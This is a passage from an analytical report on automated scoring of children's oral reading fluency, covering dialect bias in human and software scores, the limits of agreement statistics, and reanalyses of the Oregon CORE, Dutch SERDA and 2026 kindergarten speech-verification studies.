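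Beyer, Edwards and Fuller (2015), in *Misinterpretation of African American English BIN by adult speakers*, tested comprehension, not scoring. In AAE, a stressed "BIN", as in "she BIN married", places the event in the remote past. Both AAE speakers and standard English speakers could hear and produce the difference between "BIN" and "been", but only the AAE speakers understood what it meant. A scorer can therefore hear a dialect form accurately and still misjudge it. But this form rarely comes up in reading aloud, because the printed text supplies the grammar.

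*Race-Relevant Cues Influence the Processing of Linguistic Variation* (2024) reports three experiments, each with 72 participants, in which speakers of mainstream English processed sentences presented in writing, with a voice, or with a voice and a picture. Their expectations about African American speakers affected how they processed sentences that would be implausible in mainstream English. Hiding the child's face from a scorer would therefore not remove every cue to race, because the voice also carries some.

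*Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development* found that the race of the pictured speaker did not affect how accurately white listeners transcribed accented speech or how strong they thought the accent was. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments found an effect because they showed each listener several combinations of face and accent, which made the link between the two more obvious. An examiner who tests a whole class in a morning also sees many different faces, so the earlier experiments may be closer to testing conditions in schools.

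The scorer's background may also matter. In *Perceptions of Black Children's Narrative Language*, Black raters tended to give Black children's stories higher ratings than white raters did. Even certified professionals can make many errors transcribing a dialect they rarely hear. Language Jones' *Testifying While Black* describes a test in which 27 Philadelphia court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, transcribed recordings of native AAE speakers. All had to be certified as 95% accurate, mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, but 31% of their transcriptions changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it.

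These experiments give good reason to doubt that a human score is neutral, but none of them had examiners score a reading test, so they don't show how many words per minute a dialect speaker gains or loses.

### When the reference score is wrong

If examiners make systematic errors, judging software by its agreement with them can make the less accurate system look better. Suppose an AAE-speaking child reads 100 words and misreads 8. The child drops the final consonant in 10 of the 92 words read correctly, and the examiner marks all 10 wrong. The reference score is then 82, not 92. The table compares two invented systems with this examiner.

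| System | Words marked right | Agreement with examiner | Kappa | Correct readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, copies the examiner | 82 | 100% | 1.00 | 10 |
| B, judges every word correctly | 92 | 90% | 0.57 | 0 |

System A looks perfect by kappa, although it deducts ten words from the child's score because the child speaks AAE. A school that chose by kappa would reject System B, which makes no mistakes. Training on the examiner's scores has the same effect. The software learns to mark "col'" wrong, and does so more consistently as its agreement with the examiner improves.

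A system can also learn from examiners who are too lenient. If they excuse every "coal" for "cold," a system trained on their scores will learn to ignore it even when the child has misread the word. High agreement between human and machine scores is convincing only with separate evidence that the human scorers handled dialect properly. This also applies to the 2026 comparison of human and machine scores for Black and white kindergartners.

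### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use raters who know the dialect. Brown and colleagues recorded 22 African American children, aged 8 to 13, reading words such as "pound" and "toast". The children used AAE pronunciations for 31.8% of the words that differ between the dialects. A rater who spoke both dialects accepted these as correct, but one who insisted on mainstream pronunciation would have marked them wrong. Schools may find it hard to recruit raters who know the local variety. General professional training is not an adequate substitute, since the pathologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment were as open to suggestion as the other participants.

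Adding more raters helps with random slips but can make a shared bias worse. If each of three raters independently rejects a normal dialect pronunciation 60% of the time, a majority vote will reject it about 65% of the time. In another common arrangement, two raters score everything and an expert adjudicates their disagreements. Two such raters would both reject the pronunciation 36% of the time, and the expert would never see those cases. Having the expert also check a sample of the words on which the raters agree would uncover the problem, but it would take more expert time.

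Developers can instead give the software a list of accepted pronunciations, so that "col'" counts as a correct reading of "cold". Once written, the list is easy to apply, and anyone can inspect it. But it has to fit the region. When Brown and colleagues chose their words, they noted that some AAE speakers drop the final /r/ of "floor", but that those in the Upper Midwest, where the children in their study lived, do not. A list compiled there would wrongly reject that pronunciation elsewhere. Every addition also lets some misreadings through. Software that accepts "col'" for "cold" must also accept "coal", and if it accepts "fin'" with a long vowel for "find", it must also accept "fine".

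A list could apply only to children who speak the dialect. Johnson proposes giving the speech recogniser an automatic estimate of a child's dialect density so it can account for the dialect. But the estimate is sometimes wrong, and a child placed at the wrong density level could get the wrong list. The race on the child's school record would be an even worse guide.

The most direct remedy is to sample the child's ordinary speech before the test by having the child name a few pictures, including a ring. If the child calls it a "wing", the scorer can accept "wing" for the printed word "ring". This works well for a sound that a child always mispronounces, but dialect features are less regular. A child who drops half of all final consonants has a one-in-eight chance of pronouncing all of them in three sample words, and the scorer would then wrongly conclude that the child never drops them. Brown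 and colleagues used a sentence-repetition task with 60 opportunities to produce an African American English (AAE) form, which is far more reliable but hard to fit into a screening that should take minutes.

Even a perfect baseline shows only that the child normally pronounces "cold" as "col'". It cannot rule out that the child misread the word as "coal" this time. To check, someone has to wait until the timed reading is over, then ask the child what the word means or have the child point to a picture of it.

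### Whether machines would be less biased

One argument for automated scoring is that bias is hard to correct in human examiners. The measures of knowledge and attitudes did not predict the listeners' ratings, so a district could not use them to pick unbiased examiners, and no training course can correct thousands of examiners at once. Software scores are not affected by the child's face, and the same rule is applied every time. If auditors find that the software marks "col'" as an error, the developer can correct it for every school at once and rescore old recordings.

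The same uniformity is also an argument against automated scoring, because software that penalises AAE affects every AAE speaker who uses it, while an examiner who does so affects the children in one school. People also decide which pronunciations the training data label as correct, and even annotators told to accept dialect features, such as Amira Learning's, have to recognise them first. Not seeing the child can be a disadvantage too. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, listeners who saw an African American face excused some words that listeners without a picture judged to be errors. Standard software also uses none of what a teacher learns from talking with a child all year, which is much better information than a face.

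The argument against automated scoring is stronger when a product's pronunciation rules are secret, because secrecy removes the main advantage a machine has over a human examiner, which is that others can check and correct it. A system with a published list of accepted pronunciations, tested against raters who know the dialect, could well be fairer than an examiner who does not know the dialect, though it would probably still do worse than a teacher who does.

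### The risk of excusing too much

Crediting every pronunciation that might be dialect would also harm children. In Labov and Baker's study, missing endings often occurred with trouble reading the following words, especially among children who had learned to read in Spanish first. If a scorer counts every missing ending as correct, the child's score rises and the teacher has less reason to teach what the endings mean.

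Dialect can also make reading itself harder. Brown and colleagues found that AAE-speaking children had more difficulty reading aloud words that differ between the dialects than matched words that do not, and the effect was larger for children who used more AAE. Results from a computer model of learning to read suggest that this happens because a child who hears "cold" both with and without the /d/ has to learn a more complicated relation between letters and sounds. The sample of children was small, but the finding implies that part of a dialect speaker's lower score may reflect a real need for help. A developer who loosened the scoring until all groups had the same average could hide that need.

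Researchers who study language impairment face a similar choice. *Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English* describes tasks that measure how often a child marks tense and agreement, instead of excusing every omission. Among children without impairment, AAE speakers marked the regular past tense 70% of the time and speakers of Southern White English 98%. A child who marks it 65% of the time is therefore close to the average for AAE but far below the average for Southern White English. Oetting, Rivière and colleagues (2021), in *Marking of Tense and Agreement in Language Samples by Children*, compared scoring methods and cut scores for 70 kindergartners who spoke AAE and 36 who spoke Southern White English, half of them with a language impairment. A reading test could likewise compare how often a child leaves out final sounds with the usual rate among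 good readers who speak the same dialect. It would need norms for each dialect and a way to identify which dialect a child speaks.

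## How well automated passage-reading scores match human scores

Comparing the software's scores with human scores can show how many errors the software adds to those the human scorers make, but it cannot reveal a bias that both share.

Very high correlations between machine and human scores go back to at least 2011. In *Performance of Automated Scoring for Children's Oral Reading*, Downey, Rubin and colleagues (2011) tested a system from their employer, the education company Pearson. Ninety-five summer-school pupils in California, in grades 1 to 3, read DIBELS passages into a mobile phone. Teachers scored the children live, and three experts later scored the recordings. Over 261 readings, the machine's counts of correct words correlated at .99 with both the teachers' counts and the median of the experts' counts.

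Another early system, FLORA, estimated words correct per minute (WCPM) from 738 one-minute readings by children in grades 1 to 4. According to *Improving automated scoring of prosody in oral reading fluency* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), Bolaños and others extended it in 2013 to rate expression as well. The recognisers in both systems are long out of date, but correlations and average scores are still the most common evidence for newer systems.

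### The Oregon CORE study

The Computerized Oral Reading Evaluation (CORE) had two kinds of human score, while most comparisons have only one, so it can show how the software's errors compare with those that examiners make in ordinary school testing. The project ran from 2014 to 2018 in 17 schools in Oregon or Washington, according to *Measuring Oral Reading Fluency*, a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, the federal agency that paid for it. The main comparison, published in a journal in 2021, covered 902 students in grades 2 to 4, who read 13,766 passages, according to the CORE publication list.

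An examiner scored each child live, as in a normal test, and a speech recogniser scored the same reading. The reference scores came from other examiners, who later listened to the recordings in a private room with headsets and replayed anything they were unsure of. The children read standard passages of about 250 words for 60 seconds, and shorter passages of about 85, 50 and 25 words to the end.

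Nese and Kamata, in *High Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recogntion (ASR) Word Scores*, report how often each method gave a word the same mark as the reference. The table lists these figures with the differences in average WCPM. A minus sign means the score was lower than the reference. The results for 50-word passages were similar to those for the other short passages.

| Grade and passage | Word agreement, live examiner | Word agreement, recogniser | WCPM difference, live examiner | WCPM difference, recogniser |
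|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2, standard | 97% | 73% | −21.0 | −15.7 |
| Grade 2, 85 words | 98% | 89% | +2.1 | −4.7 |
| Grade 2, 25 words | 97% | 89% | +5.3 | −3.0 |
| Grade 3, standard | 97% | 85% | −13.4 | −10.6 |
| Grade 3, 85 words | 98% | 92% | +3.1 | −5.1 |
| Grade 3, 25 words | 98% | 93% | +7.2 | −3.3 |
| Grade 4, standard | 97% | 85% | −11.1 | −13.9 |
| Grade 4, 85 words | 98% | 93% | +3.8 | −4.1 |
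| Grade 4, 25 words | 98% | 94% | +9.3 | −3.6 |

Live examiners agreed with the reference on 97% to 99% of words, and the recogniser on 73% to 94%. The recogniser's agreement was lowest for second graders reading standard passages, the kind that schools normally use. Agreement also varied most for these readings, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for the recogniser and 3 for live examiners. One possible reason is that the children stopped partway through these passages, so the recogniser also had to detect where the reading ended.

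Even 89% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because children read most words correctly. In *Comparing Passage Lengths and Human vs Speech Recognition Scoring*, which reports preliminary results from the same project, Nese, Alonzo and Kamata found that scorers marked 3% to 10% of words as incorrect on average, depending on the grade, passage length and scoring method. A program that accepted every word would therefore have agreed with the reference on at least 90% of the words in the shorter passages, slightly more than the recogniser did in grade 2.

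The preliminary results also include kappas between the recogniser and the live examiners of .82 in grade 2, .90 in grade 3 and .91 in grade 4. These are probably too high. When scorers mark at most a tenth of words wrong, a kappa of .90 means they agree on at least about 98% of words, well above the recogniser's later results. The figures may be raw agreement instead, since the accompanying graph has that label.

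Nese and colleagues left out twelve second and third graders for whom one method's WCPM was more than 1.9 times another's, which is another reason for caution. A school would most need to know about these children, because a difference that large can make a struggling reader's score look average.

### Why total scores agreed better than word judgements

This is partly because false acceptances cancel false rejections. On the 85-word passages in grade 2, the recogniser's output differed from the reference on 11% of words. If all of these had been false rejections, a child reading 90 words per minute would have scored about 10 words per minute too low. The average score was only 4.7 too low, so the recogniser probably accepted enough misread words to offset about half of that loss.

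The recogniser's score and the reference score from the recordings also used the same reading time, which the software measured from each child's first word to the last. Any error in that time changed both scores by the same proportion. If a school compared the software with a teacher using a stopwatch, differences in timing could also make the scores disagree.

The live examiners used a stopwatch, and their times were one to two seconds shorter than the reference times, which makes a large difference on a short passage. A child who reads 25 words correctly in 15 seconds scores 100 words correct per minute, but the same child would score 91 if the recorded time were 1.5 seconds longer. The live scores on short passages were therefore higher than the reference scores, even though the examiners agreed about nearly every word.

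The score gap on the standard passages is harder to explain. In grade 2, the live scores were 21 words per minute below the reference, although the two groups of examiners agreed on 97% of words. At around 100 words per minute, disagreement on 3% of words can explain only about 3 words per minute of that gap. The rest must come from timing or from the live and reference scores not covering all the same readings.

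The CORE researchers concluded that schools can use speech recognition to score passages. The averages partly support this, because the recogniser's words correct per minute (WCPM) score was often as close to the reference as the live examiner's was. But most of the examiner's difference from the reference came from timing rather than from judging words. A timing difference affects all children similarly, and a school can remove it with a clearer rule for starting and stopping the clock. The software's word errors depend on how well it recognises a particular child's speech, so no single correction will remove them.

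The project also tested how scores from its complete system relate to reading skill. They generally predicted later reading comprehension and state test scores better than a traditional one-minute test did. They also had less statistical uncertainty, especially for weak readers. But the system combined automated scoring with shorter passages and a new statistical model of speed and accuracy. Any of these changes could explain the improvements, so the results do not show that the recogniser judged the words well.

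### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It can be high even if many scores are wrong, as long as the errors are small compared with the differences between children. In the invented example below, the software scores each of two dialect speakers 12 words per minute too low and everyone else 6 too high.

| Child | Human WCPM | Automated WCPM | Error |
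|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| B | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| C, dialect speaker | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| D | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| E, dialect speaker | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| F | 120 | 126 | +6 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The automated and human scores have the same average and a correlation of .97, but the automated scores are 12 words per minute lower than the human scores for both dialect speakers. Child C reads 20 words per minute faster than child B, but the automated scores show a difference of only 2.

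The correlation would be much lower if the children's scores were closer together. Suppose their human scores were 60, 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80, and the software made the same errors. The averages would still match, but the correlation would be only .52. A study that combines first graders with fluent third graders will therefore report a higher correlation than one that covers a single reading group, even if the software is equally accurate in both.

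Students in real samples also vary widely. In *Auxillary Model Building* (Nese and Kamata, 2019), differences between students accounted for 68% to 77% of the variation in CORE's WCPM scores, and the passage accounted for 4% to 8%.

It is possible to work out roughly how much error a correlation leaves. The standard error of estimate is the typical distance between a child's actual automated score and the one predicted from the human score:

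Standard error of estimate ≈ standard deviation of the automated scores × √(1 − r²)

Downey and colleagues had each pupil read three passages and used the median as the pupil's score. The machine's scores had a standard deviation of 39.3 words and a correlation of .994 with the experts' scores, which gives an error of about 4.3 words, close to the 4.25 that the researchers report. They report an error of 1.80 for the teachers, less than half the machine's, although the teachers' correlation with the experts was only slightly higher, at .999. The researchers also write that machine scores were almost always within a word or two of the human ones, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 4.25 unless a few children account for most of it.

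Some individual readings had much larger errors. One child read quickly but quietly, and the phone picked up only some of the words. The teacher counted 141 correct words and the machine counted 76. Another child, who had an unusually high voice, read 21 words correctly, but the machine counted only 10. A third child sounded words out letter by letter and received a score of 21 from the machine but 3 from the teacher. By Hasbrouck and Tindal's norms for the winter of first grade, a score of 3 is below the 10th percentile and 21 is above the 25th, so this error could hide a child's severe difficulties.

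Taking the median of three passages removes an error that affects only one of them. It would not have corrected the score of the child who sounded out the letters, because the machine scored that child too high on all three. The analysis also left out eight children who were missing a teacher's score. In one case, the system had stopped recording early because the child read too quietly. The correlation for the eight children's remaining readings was also .99, but in a school, a child whose reading cannot be recorded gets no score.

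The Ghanaian comparison of Whisper with human raters has similar limits. Henkel and colleagues chose 60 recordings for their sound quality and completeness from a set covering 162 students aged 13 to 18. The students read passages of about 100 words, written for an international test of fourth graders. Scores averaged 113 WCPM from the human raters and 110 from Whisper's transcripts, with a correlation of .964. Both scores used the same clip length, so, as in CORE, timing could not cause a difference between them.

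Automated and human scores for individual students differed by an average of 5 words per minute. Since the automated average was 3 lower, roughly four-fifths of the total error came from scores that were too low. An average error of 5 could mean that the software was wrong by 5 for every student, or by 2 for 50 students and by 20 for the other 10. The second possibility would be far worse for a school, but Henkel and colleagues do not report how the errors were distributed.

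The paper describes the difference as small, which is reasonable for teenagers reading more than 100 words per minute. For a first grader who reads 16, an error of 5 would be almost a third of the score. The error might be smaller for beginners, though, because they read fewer words and so give the software fewer chances to make a mistake. Only a test with beginners can settle this. A school also has to score unclear and unfinished recordings, which this comparison excluded.

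### Word errors and reading scores in Dutch

Dutch researchers have published more detail about individual words. The SERDA app records Dutch children reading word lists and passages and uses speech recognition to score their reading. Van der Velde tested it at 19 schools with 653 second and third graders, whose average age was seven and a half.

Human scores were available for only part of the material. For the word lists, the adults running the test marked misread words live. Any word they did not mark counted as correct, so some of the software's apparent false rejections may be misreadings that the adults missed. The children read the passages too fast for live marking, so two linguistics graduates transcribed 18 readings afterwards. The table treats misread words as the cases to detect and again reports agreement as the Matthews correlation coefficient.

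| | Word lists | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Words compared | 16,650 | 3,156 |
| Words misread | 2,117 | 542 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 76% |
| Specificity | 69% | 86% |
| Precision | 31% | 54% |
| Agreement | .43 | .55 |

The app caught most misreadings, but it also rejected 31% of correctly read words in the lists and 14% in the passages. At these rates, a child who read 44 words correctly on a 50-word list would receive credit for about 31. In a 175-word passage, a typical child read about 145 words correctly and would receive credit for about 132.

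Van der Velde correctly attributes the low precision partly to the rarity of misreadings. When most words are read correctly, even a small rate of false rejections produces many false alarms. But specificity does not depend on how rare misreadings are, and it was also low, at 69%.

The two human transcribers did not agree closely either. Their agreement was .59, only slightly better than the app's .55 for passages. The .59 is a rough estimate because they both transcribed only three of the same readings, but it suggests that the human transcripts were too uncertain a reference for the software to reach an agreement near 1.

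Despite these errors, SERDA's scores corresponded well with those from established tests. Its passage WCPM correlated at .80 with AVI, a Dutch test in which teachers listen to children read passages of increasing difficulty. SERDA's estimate of passage reading speed alone correlated at .78, but its estimate of accuracy correlated at only .42. Most of the agreement could therefore come from speed, which the software can measure fairly well without judging every word correctly. Accuracy also varies less between children than speed does at this age, which would lower its correlation even if the scoring were perfect.

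The scores were also very consistent, with reliability estimates between .96 and 1.0. Van der Velde therefore considers them good enough to inform everyday teaching, but advises against using them for high-stakes decisions yet because agreement with human scorers was only moderate. This distinction seems right, because a teacher who sees an implausibly low score can listen to the child again, but an automatic placement decision may not allow that.

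A system can also report almost the right number of errors without finding the right ones. One example is the recogniser to which Molenaar and colleagues gave both the printed text and human transcripts. It judged the children's words as follows:

| | Child misread the word | Child read the word correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked it wrong | 205 | 72 |
| Software marked it right | 166 | 12,706 |

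The software marked 2.1% of words as misread, close to the 2.8% that the children actually misread. Molenaar and colleagues take this as a sign that it spots reading errors well, but the totals were close because 72 correctly read words marked as errors partly offset 166 missed misreadings. On a 100-word passage, a typical child's score would be less than one word too high, but a list of errors for the teacher would leave out nearly half of them.

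Measures of the flow of reading may suffer less from such mistakes. Harmsen and colleagues calculated 15 fluency measures from both automatic and human transcripts of 244 recordings of children aged 6 to 13, and the two sets of results correlated strongly for 12 of the measures. Because the researchers applied the same formulas to both transcripts, the comparison tests only whether the software can replace the transcriber, not whether a teacher would call the same children fluent.

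### Scoring expression

Software is much less accurate at judging expression. Wang and colleagues used 5,841 recordings from the CORE project, in which 1,811 students in grades 2 to 4 read passages of about 50 to 100 words. They trained neural networks to predict human ratings on a four-level scale, using features such as loudness and pitch. The highest accuracy on recordings with an unfamiliar student or passage was 62.5%.

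An earlier system was 86.4% accurate on familiar material but only 57% accurate on unfamiliar students or passages, so the new result is a modest improvement. Human raters gave half of the recordings a 3, so a program that always answered "3" would be right about 50% of the time and within one level about 83% of the time. Agreement within one level is therefore an easy standard to meet.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on whether the system's training data included the student than on whether it included the passage. This is a drawback for screening, because the child is usually not in the training data. They also report that another system, FLORA, assigned the same level as human raters to 76% of readings, while a 2024 system for students aged 10 to 14 matched the human rating exactly only 38% of the time. The samples and methods differ too much to rank the systems.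 Human ratings of expression are subjective, which limits how well any software can match them.

### Results for different groups of children

The studies include some of the children for whom speech recognition is least reliable, but mostly combine their results with everyone else's.

| Study | Children or recordings | How the results are broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Downey and colleagues | 87 children in grades 1 to 3, including some English learners | By grade |
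| Nese and Kamata | 902 students in grades 2 to 4 | By grade and passage length |
| Van der Velde | 653 children in grades 2 and 3 | By type of reading task |
| Molenaar and colleagues | 71 native speakers of Dutch, aged 7 to 11 | By recogniser only |
| Henkel and colleagues | 60 recordings of students aged 13 to 18 | No breakdown of WCPM |

None of the agreement figures in this section is specific to dialect speakers. Downey and colleagues knew that their sample included English learners but did not record which children they were. Van der Velde chose schools to represent the Netherlands' dialect regions, though too few were from the western region. This makes the sample more representative, but the agreement figures combine all regions, so a high error rate in one region could go unnoticed.

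The CORE researchers compared human and automated scores separately for students with disabilities and those receiving English-learner support, but their word-agreement figures by grade combine these students with the rest. The *Amira Equity White Paper*, from the company Amira Learning, reports 95.8% accuracy for speakers whose native language is not English and 96.9% agreement overall.

Henkel and colleagues compared transcription accuracy in two countries, but not the resulting WCPM scores. Whisper's word error rate (WER) was 13.5% for Ghanaian students, most of whom spoke English as a second or third language, and 10.2% for 45 recordings of American children in grades 3 to 5. The researchers call the gap modest, but it might have been wider if the students had been the same age, because the Ghanaian students were several years older and older students' voices are usually easier to recognise.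 However, background noise in the Ghanaian classrooms may have caused part of the gap.

Breakdowns by grade are only a rough substitute for results by reading level. CORE's word agreement on the shorter passages rose from 89% in grade 2 to about 94% in grade 4. Older children have more mature voices and read better, so the rise could come from either. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare strong and weak readers of the same age. Van der Velde likewise recommends testing the software on samples made up mainly of strong or weak readers. His sample had too many high-performing schools, so its average results may be better than a school with many struggling readers should expect.

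## Automated scoring of single words and sounds in Black and White kindergartners

The most detailed public test of software that scores single-word answers is a 2026 study of 429 kindergartners from 20 schools in three southeastern and northeastern U.S. states. It is one of the few to report results separately for Black and white children.

Research staff and graduate students gave the children three tasks from the researchers' own screening system and scored each answer live on a tablet. In the blending task, a child hears a word in pieces, for example "cup" and "cake", and says the whole word. The other tasks were naming pictures, which tests vocabulary, and reading single printed words. At the same time, speech verification software from SoapBox Labs, a company that specialises in children's voices, gave each recording a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers tried five thresholds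 for marking an answer right, from 50 to 90. These are the results at 50:

| Task | Words | Marked right by humans | Marked right by the system | Average kappa per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending sounds | 26 | 66% | 23% | .15 |
| Naming pictures | 17 | 62% | 60% | .70 |
| Reading words | 32 | 79% | 74% | .52 |

The system agreed well with human scorers on pictures, moderately on printed words and hardly better than chance on blending. In word reading, its pass rate was only 5 points below the human scorers' rate, but they often disagreed on which answers should pass (kappa = .52).

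The human scores are an imperfect reference. The assessors had to pass a test on every step of the procedure before they started, but that doesn't show how often two of them would score an answer the same way. Some of the disagreements are therefore probably human mistakes, though these could hardly explain a 43-point difference in blending.

### How to read the accuracy figures

The study also reports sensitivity and specificity, but its definitions are inconsistent with its numbers. It defines sensitivity as the share of answers marked correct by humans that the system also marked correct, and reports 0.95 for blending. But humans marked 66% of the answers correct and the system marked 23% correct, so sensitivity could be at most 23 ÷ 66, or 0.35.

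The effect of the threshold is another sign of the problem. A stricter threshold can only make the system reject more answers, so it cannot raise the share of correct answers that the system accepts. Yet the reported sensitivity rises with the threshold in all three tasks, and in word reading it rises from 0.77 to 0.97.

The figures make sense if "positive" means an incorrect answer. *Speech Enabled Reading Fluency Assessment* (2025), the journal article by van der Velde, Harmsen and colleagues on the Dutch SERDA app, codes its data this way. In that case, the system rejected 95% of the wrong answers in blending and accepted only 26% of the right ones. It would have accepted about 19% of all answers, which is close to the reported 23%. Under the published definition, it would have accepted 88%. The small difference between 19% and 23% may arise because the averages cover slightly different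 sets of answers.

The predictive values, which are the shares of the system's passes and fails that humans agreed with, need the same correction. In blending, humans agreed with 89% of the passes, so a teacher could put some trust in a pass. But humans agreed with only 43% of the fails, and the rest were false rejections.

### What the threshold changes

The table gives the corrected figures for all five thresholds. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the human mark.

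| Threshold | Blending: right accepted | Blending: wrong rejected | Pictures: right accepted | Pictures: wrong rejected | Reading: right accepted | Reading: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 95% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | 24% | 96% | 82% | 91% | 77% | 82% |
| 70 | 22% | 97% | 78% | 95% | 71% | 88% |
| 80 | 18% | 98% | 73% | 97% | 65% | 92% |
| 90 | 12% | 99% | 62% | 98% | 52% | 97% |

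In word reading, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 reduced false acceptances from 23% to 3% of wrong answers but increased false rejections from 19% to 48% of right answers. At these rates, a child who read 24 of 32 words correctly would score about 21 at a threshold of 50 and about 13 at 90. A school that buys a screener may not know which threshold the developer chose.

Raw agreement with the human marks was highest at a threshold of 50 in every task. That was the lowest threshold in the study, so a lower one might have worked better. But in blending, about three-quarters of the right answers had a confidence score below 50, so lowering the threshold slightly would probably not be enough. A much lower threshold would help only if wrong answers had even lower confidence scores.

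### Why blending scores were so low

In both blending and picture naming, the child says a single familiar word. Kappas were .16 or less for blending words such as "baby", "fish" and "rabbit", but above .80 for picture names such as "parachute" and "binoculars". Difficult pronunciation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low kappas for blending.

The researchers suggest that children paused, hesitated and corrected themselves as they put the sounds together. Children often do this even when they read single words. In another team's 2007 recordings of children from kindergarten to second grade, more than a fifth of the children hesitated, whispered, sounded a word out or stretched its first sounds. But if hesitation were the whole explanation, word reading should have been affected nearly as much.

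Another possibility is that some recordings contained more than the child's answer. The developers of ROAR, Stanford University's online reading assessment, had this problem with a task in which children name rows of letters as fast as they can. Many of the recordings with inconsistent timing included an adult explaining what to do. The KIRA screener ignores an adult's voice because it matches the expected word poorly. Dong and colleagues explain that this works because the examiner's permitted prompts never include that word. In blending, however, the prompt contains every part of the word.

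If prompts or badly timed recordings caused many of the rejections, the system should have rejected easy and hard words at similar rates. The blending results partly fit this: the standard deviation of pass rates across words was 20 percentage points for human scorers and 8 for the system. This is weak evidence, because a system that rejects most answers for any reason has less room for its pass rates to vary. Someone would have to listen to a sample of the rejected recordings to find out what caused the rejections.

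Software can do better at this task. The TBall project tested 193 children on blending. Hesitations and accents also caused errors at first, but after the engineers trained the system to detect them, its scores were comparable to those given by humans, according to a 2009 report.

### Results for Black and white children

About 31% of the children were Black and 47% were white, not counting Hispanic and multiracial children. The table gives the results at a threshold of 50, again using the corrected definitions.

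| | Blending, Black | Blending, white | Pictures, Black | Pictures, white | Reading, Black | Reading, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked right by humans | 59% | 74% | 53% | 69% | 92% | 78% |
| Marked right by the system | 23% | 25% | 53% | 64% | 84% | 72% |
| False rejections, share of right answers | 72% | 74% | 13% | 14% | 12% | 15% |
| False acceptances, share of wrong answers | 5% | 6% | 14% | 14% | 33% | 28% |
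| Share of the system's fails that humans agreed with | 54% | 37% | 85% | 74% | 34% | 58% |
| Kappa | .21 | .14 | .73 | .69 | .39 | .52 |

False rejections were about as common for Black children as for white children in every task. At a threshold of 90, the rates for word reading were much higher but still similar, at 44% for Black children and 41% for white children.

The bottom two rows seem to show a different pattern. In word reading, humans agreed with 58% of the fails the system gave white children but only 34% of those it gave Black children. In blending, agreement was higher for Black children. Most of the difference in both tasks comes from the groups' different pass rates because, as in the Dutch data, false alarms make up more of the fails when real errors are rare.

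A hypothetical system with the same error rates for everyone shows the effect. It scores 1,000 answers from each group and rejects 13% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. These rates are close to the average for the two groups in word reading.

| | 78% of answers right | 92% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 101 | 120 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 154 | 56 |
| Share of fails that are real errors | 60% | 32% |
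| Kappa | .54 | .37 |

These figures are very close to the real ones, even though the invented system treats every answer alike. The lower kappa for Black children in word reading and the higher one in blending are therefore poor evidence that the software recognises one group's speech better than the other's.

Pass rates still matter to teachers who use the results. If a class reads 92% of the words correctly, about two-thirds of the words the software marks wrong will be ones the children read correctly. Good readers of any race also lose more points than weak readers, because they have more correct answers that the system can wrongly reject and fewer errors that it can wrongly accept.

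The word-reading results for Black children are uncertain, because they seem to rest on few answers. The 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from .21 to .57, compared with .46 to .58 for white children. Raw agreement in the full sample was 80%, lower than for either Black (87%) or white children (82%), so the comparison by race may leave out many of the answers. This could also explain why Black children did so much better than white children in word reading but worse in the other two tasks. The researchers suggest that the reading task contains dialect features that favour Black children, but they offer no direct evidence.

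The study did not measure dialect, so it cannot show how the software scores children who speak African American English (AAE). Suppose three in ten of the Black children have high dialect density, and the software rejects 20% of their right answers but just under 9% of those from the other Black children. The average for Black children would still be 12%, slightly lower than the rate for white children.

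The researchers point out that six of the picture names, including "feather" and "dancing", end in letters whose sounds AAE speakers may leave out, and that software may need to accept the shorter forms. This is a sensible precaution, but the results do not show a particular problem with these words. Their kappas averaged .67, compared with .71 for the remaining eleven words, and the average was pulled down by "ladder", which had a kappa of only .16. The other five averaged .77. A proper test would compare how often the software wrongly rejects each word for children who do and do not speak AAE.

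### Whether the human scores were biased

In blending, white children's pass rate was 15 points higher than Black children's when humans scored the responses, but only 2 points higher when the system did. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.32 for the human scores and 0.05 for the system's. The researchers suggest that the larger gap in the human scores may reflect implicit bias.

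Poor measurement would produce the same pattern without any bias. If the system treats both groups alike, its errors shrink the gap by a predictable amount:

Gap in system pass rates = gap in human pass rates × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

In blending, the system accepted 26% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a difference of 21 percentage points. Even if every human mark were correct, that difference would shrink a 15-point racial gap to 15 × 0.21, or about 3 points, close to the 2 points in the study. For picture naming, the same calculation shrinks a 16-point gap to about 12 points, and the actual figure was 11. A system that rejected every answer would show no racial gap, and neither would one that marked answers at random.

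Word reading is the best evidence against the bias explanation. Black children scored higher than White children on this task, and the system narrowed that gap as well, from 14 points in the human scores to 12 at a threshold of 50 and 6 at a threshold of 90. If human bias explained all three results, the assessors must have marked Black children too harshly in two tasks and too generously in the third, whereas measurement error narrows the gap whichever group is ahead.

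The assessors may still have been biased in either direction, since listeners in Evans and colleagues' experiment were more lenient towards children they took to be Black. But a smaller gap in the machine scores is not evidence of bias. Testing for bias would require raters who know the children's dialects to rescore the same recordings.

### Why the best threshold varied by word

As the threshold rose from 50 to 90, kappa fell from .81 to .10 for "binoculars" but rose from .68 to .84 for "heel." The best threshold for a word lies between the confidence scores of its right and wrong answers, and these differ from word to word. "Binoculars" has many sounds for a five-year-old to simplify, so a right answer may get a fairly low score, but few wrong answers sound like it. "Heel" is short and resembles many other words, so a wrong answer may score quite highly, and only a strict threshold will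 reject it.

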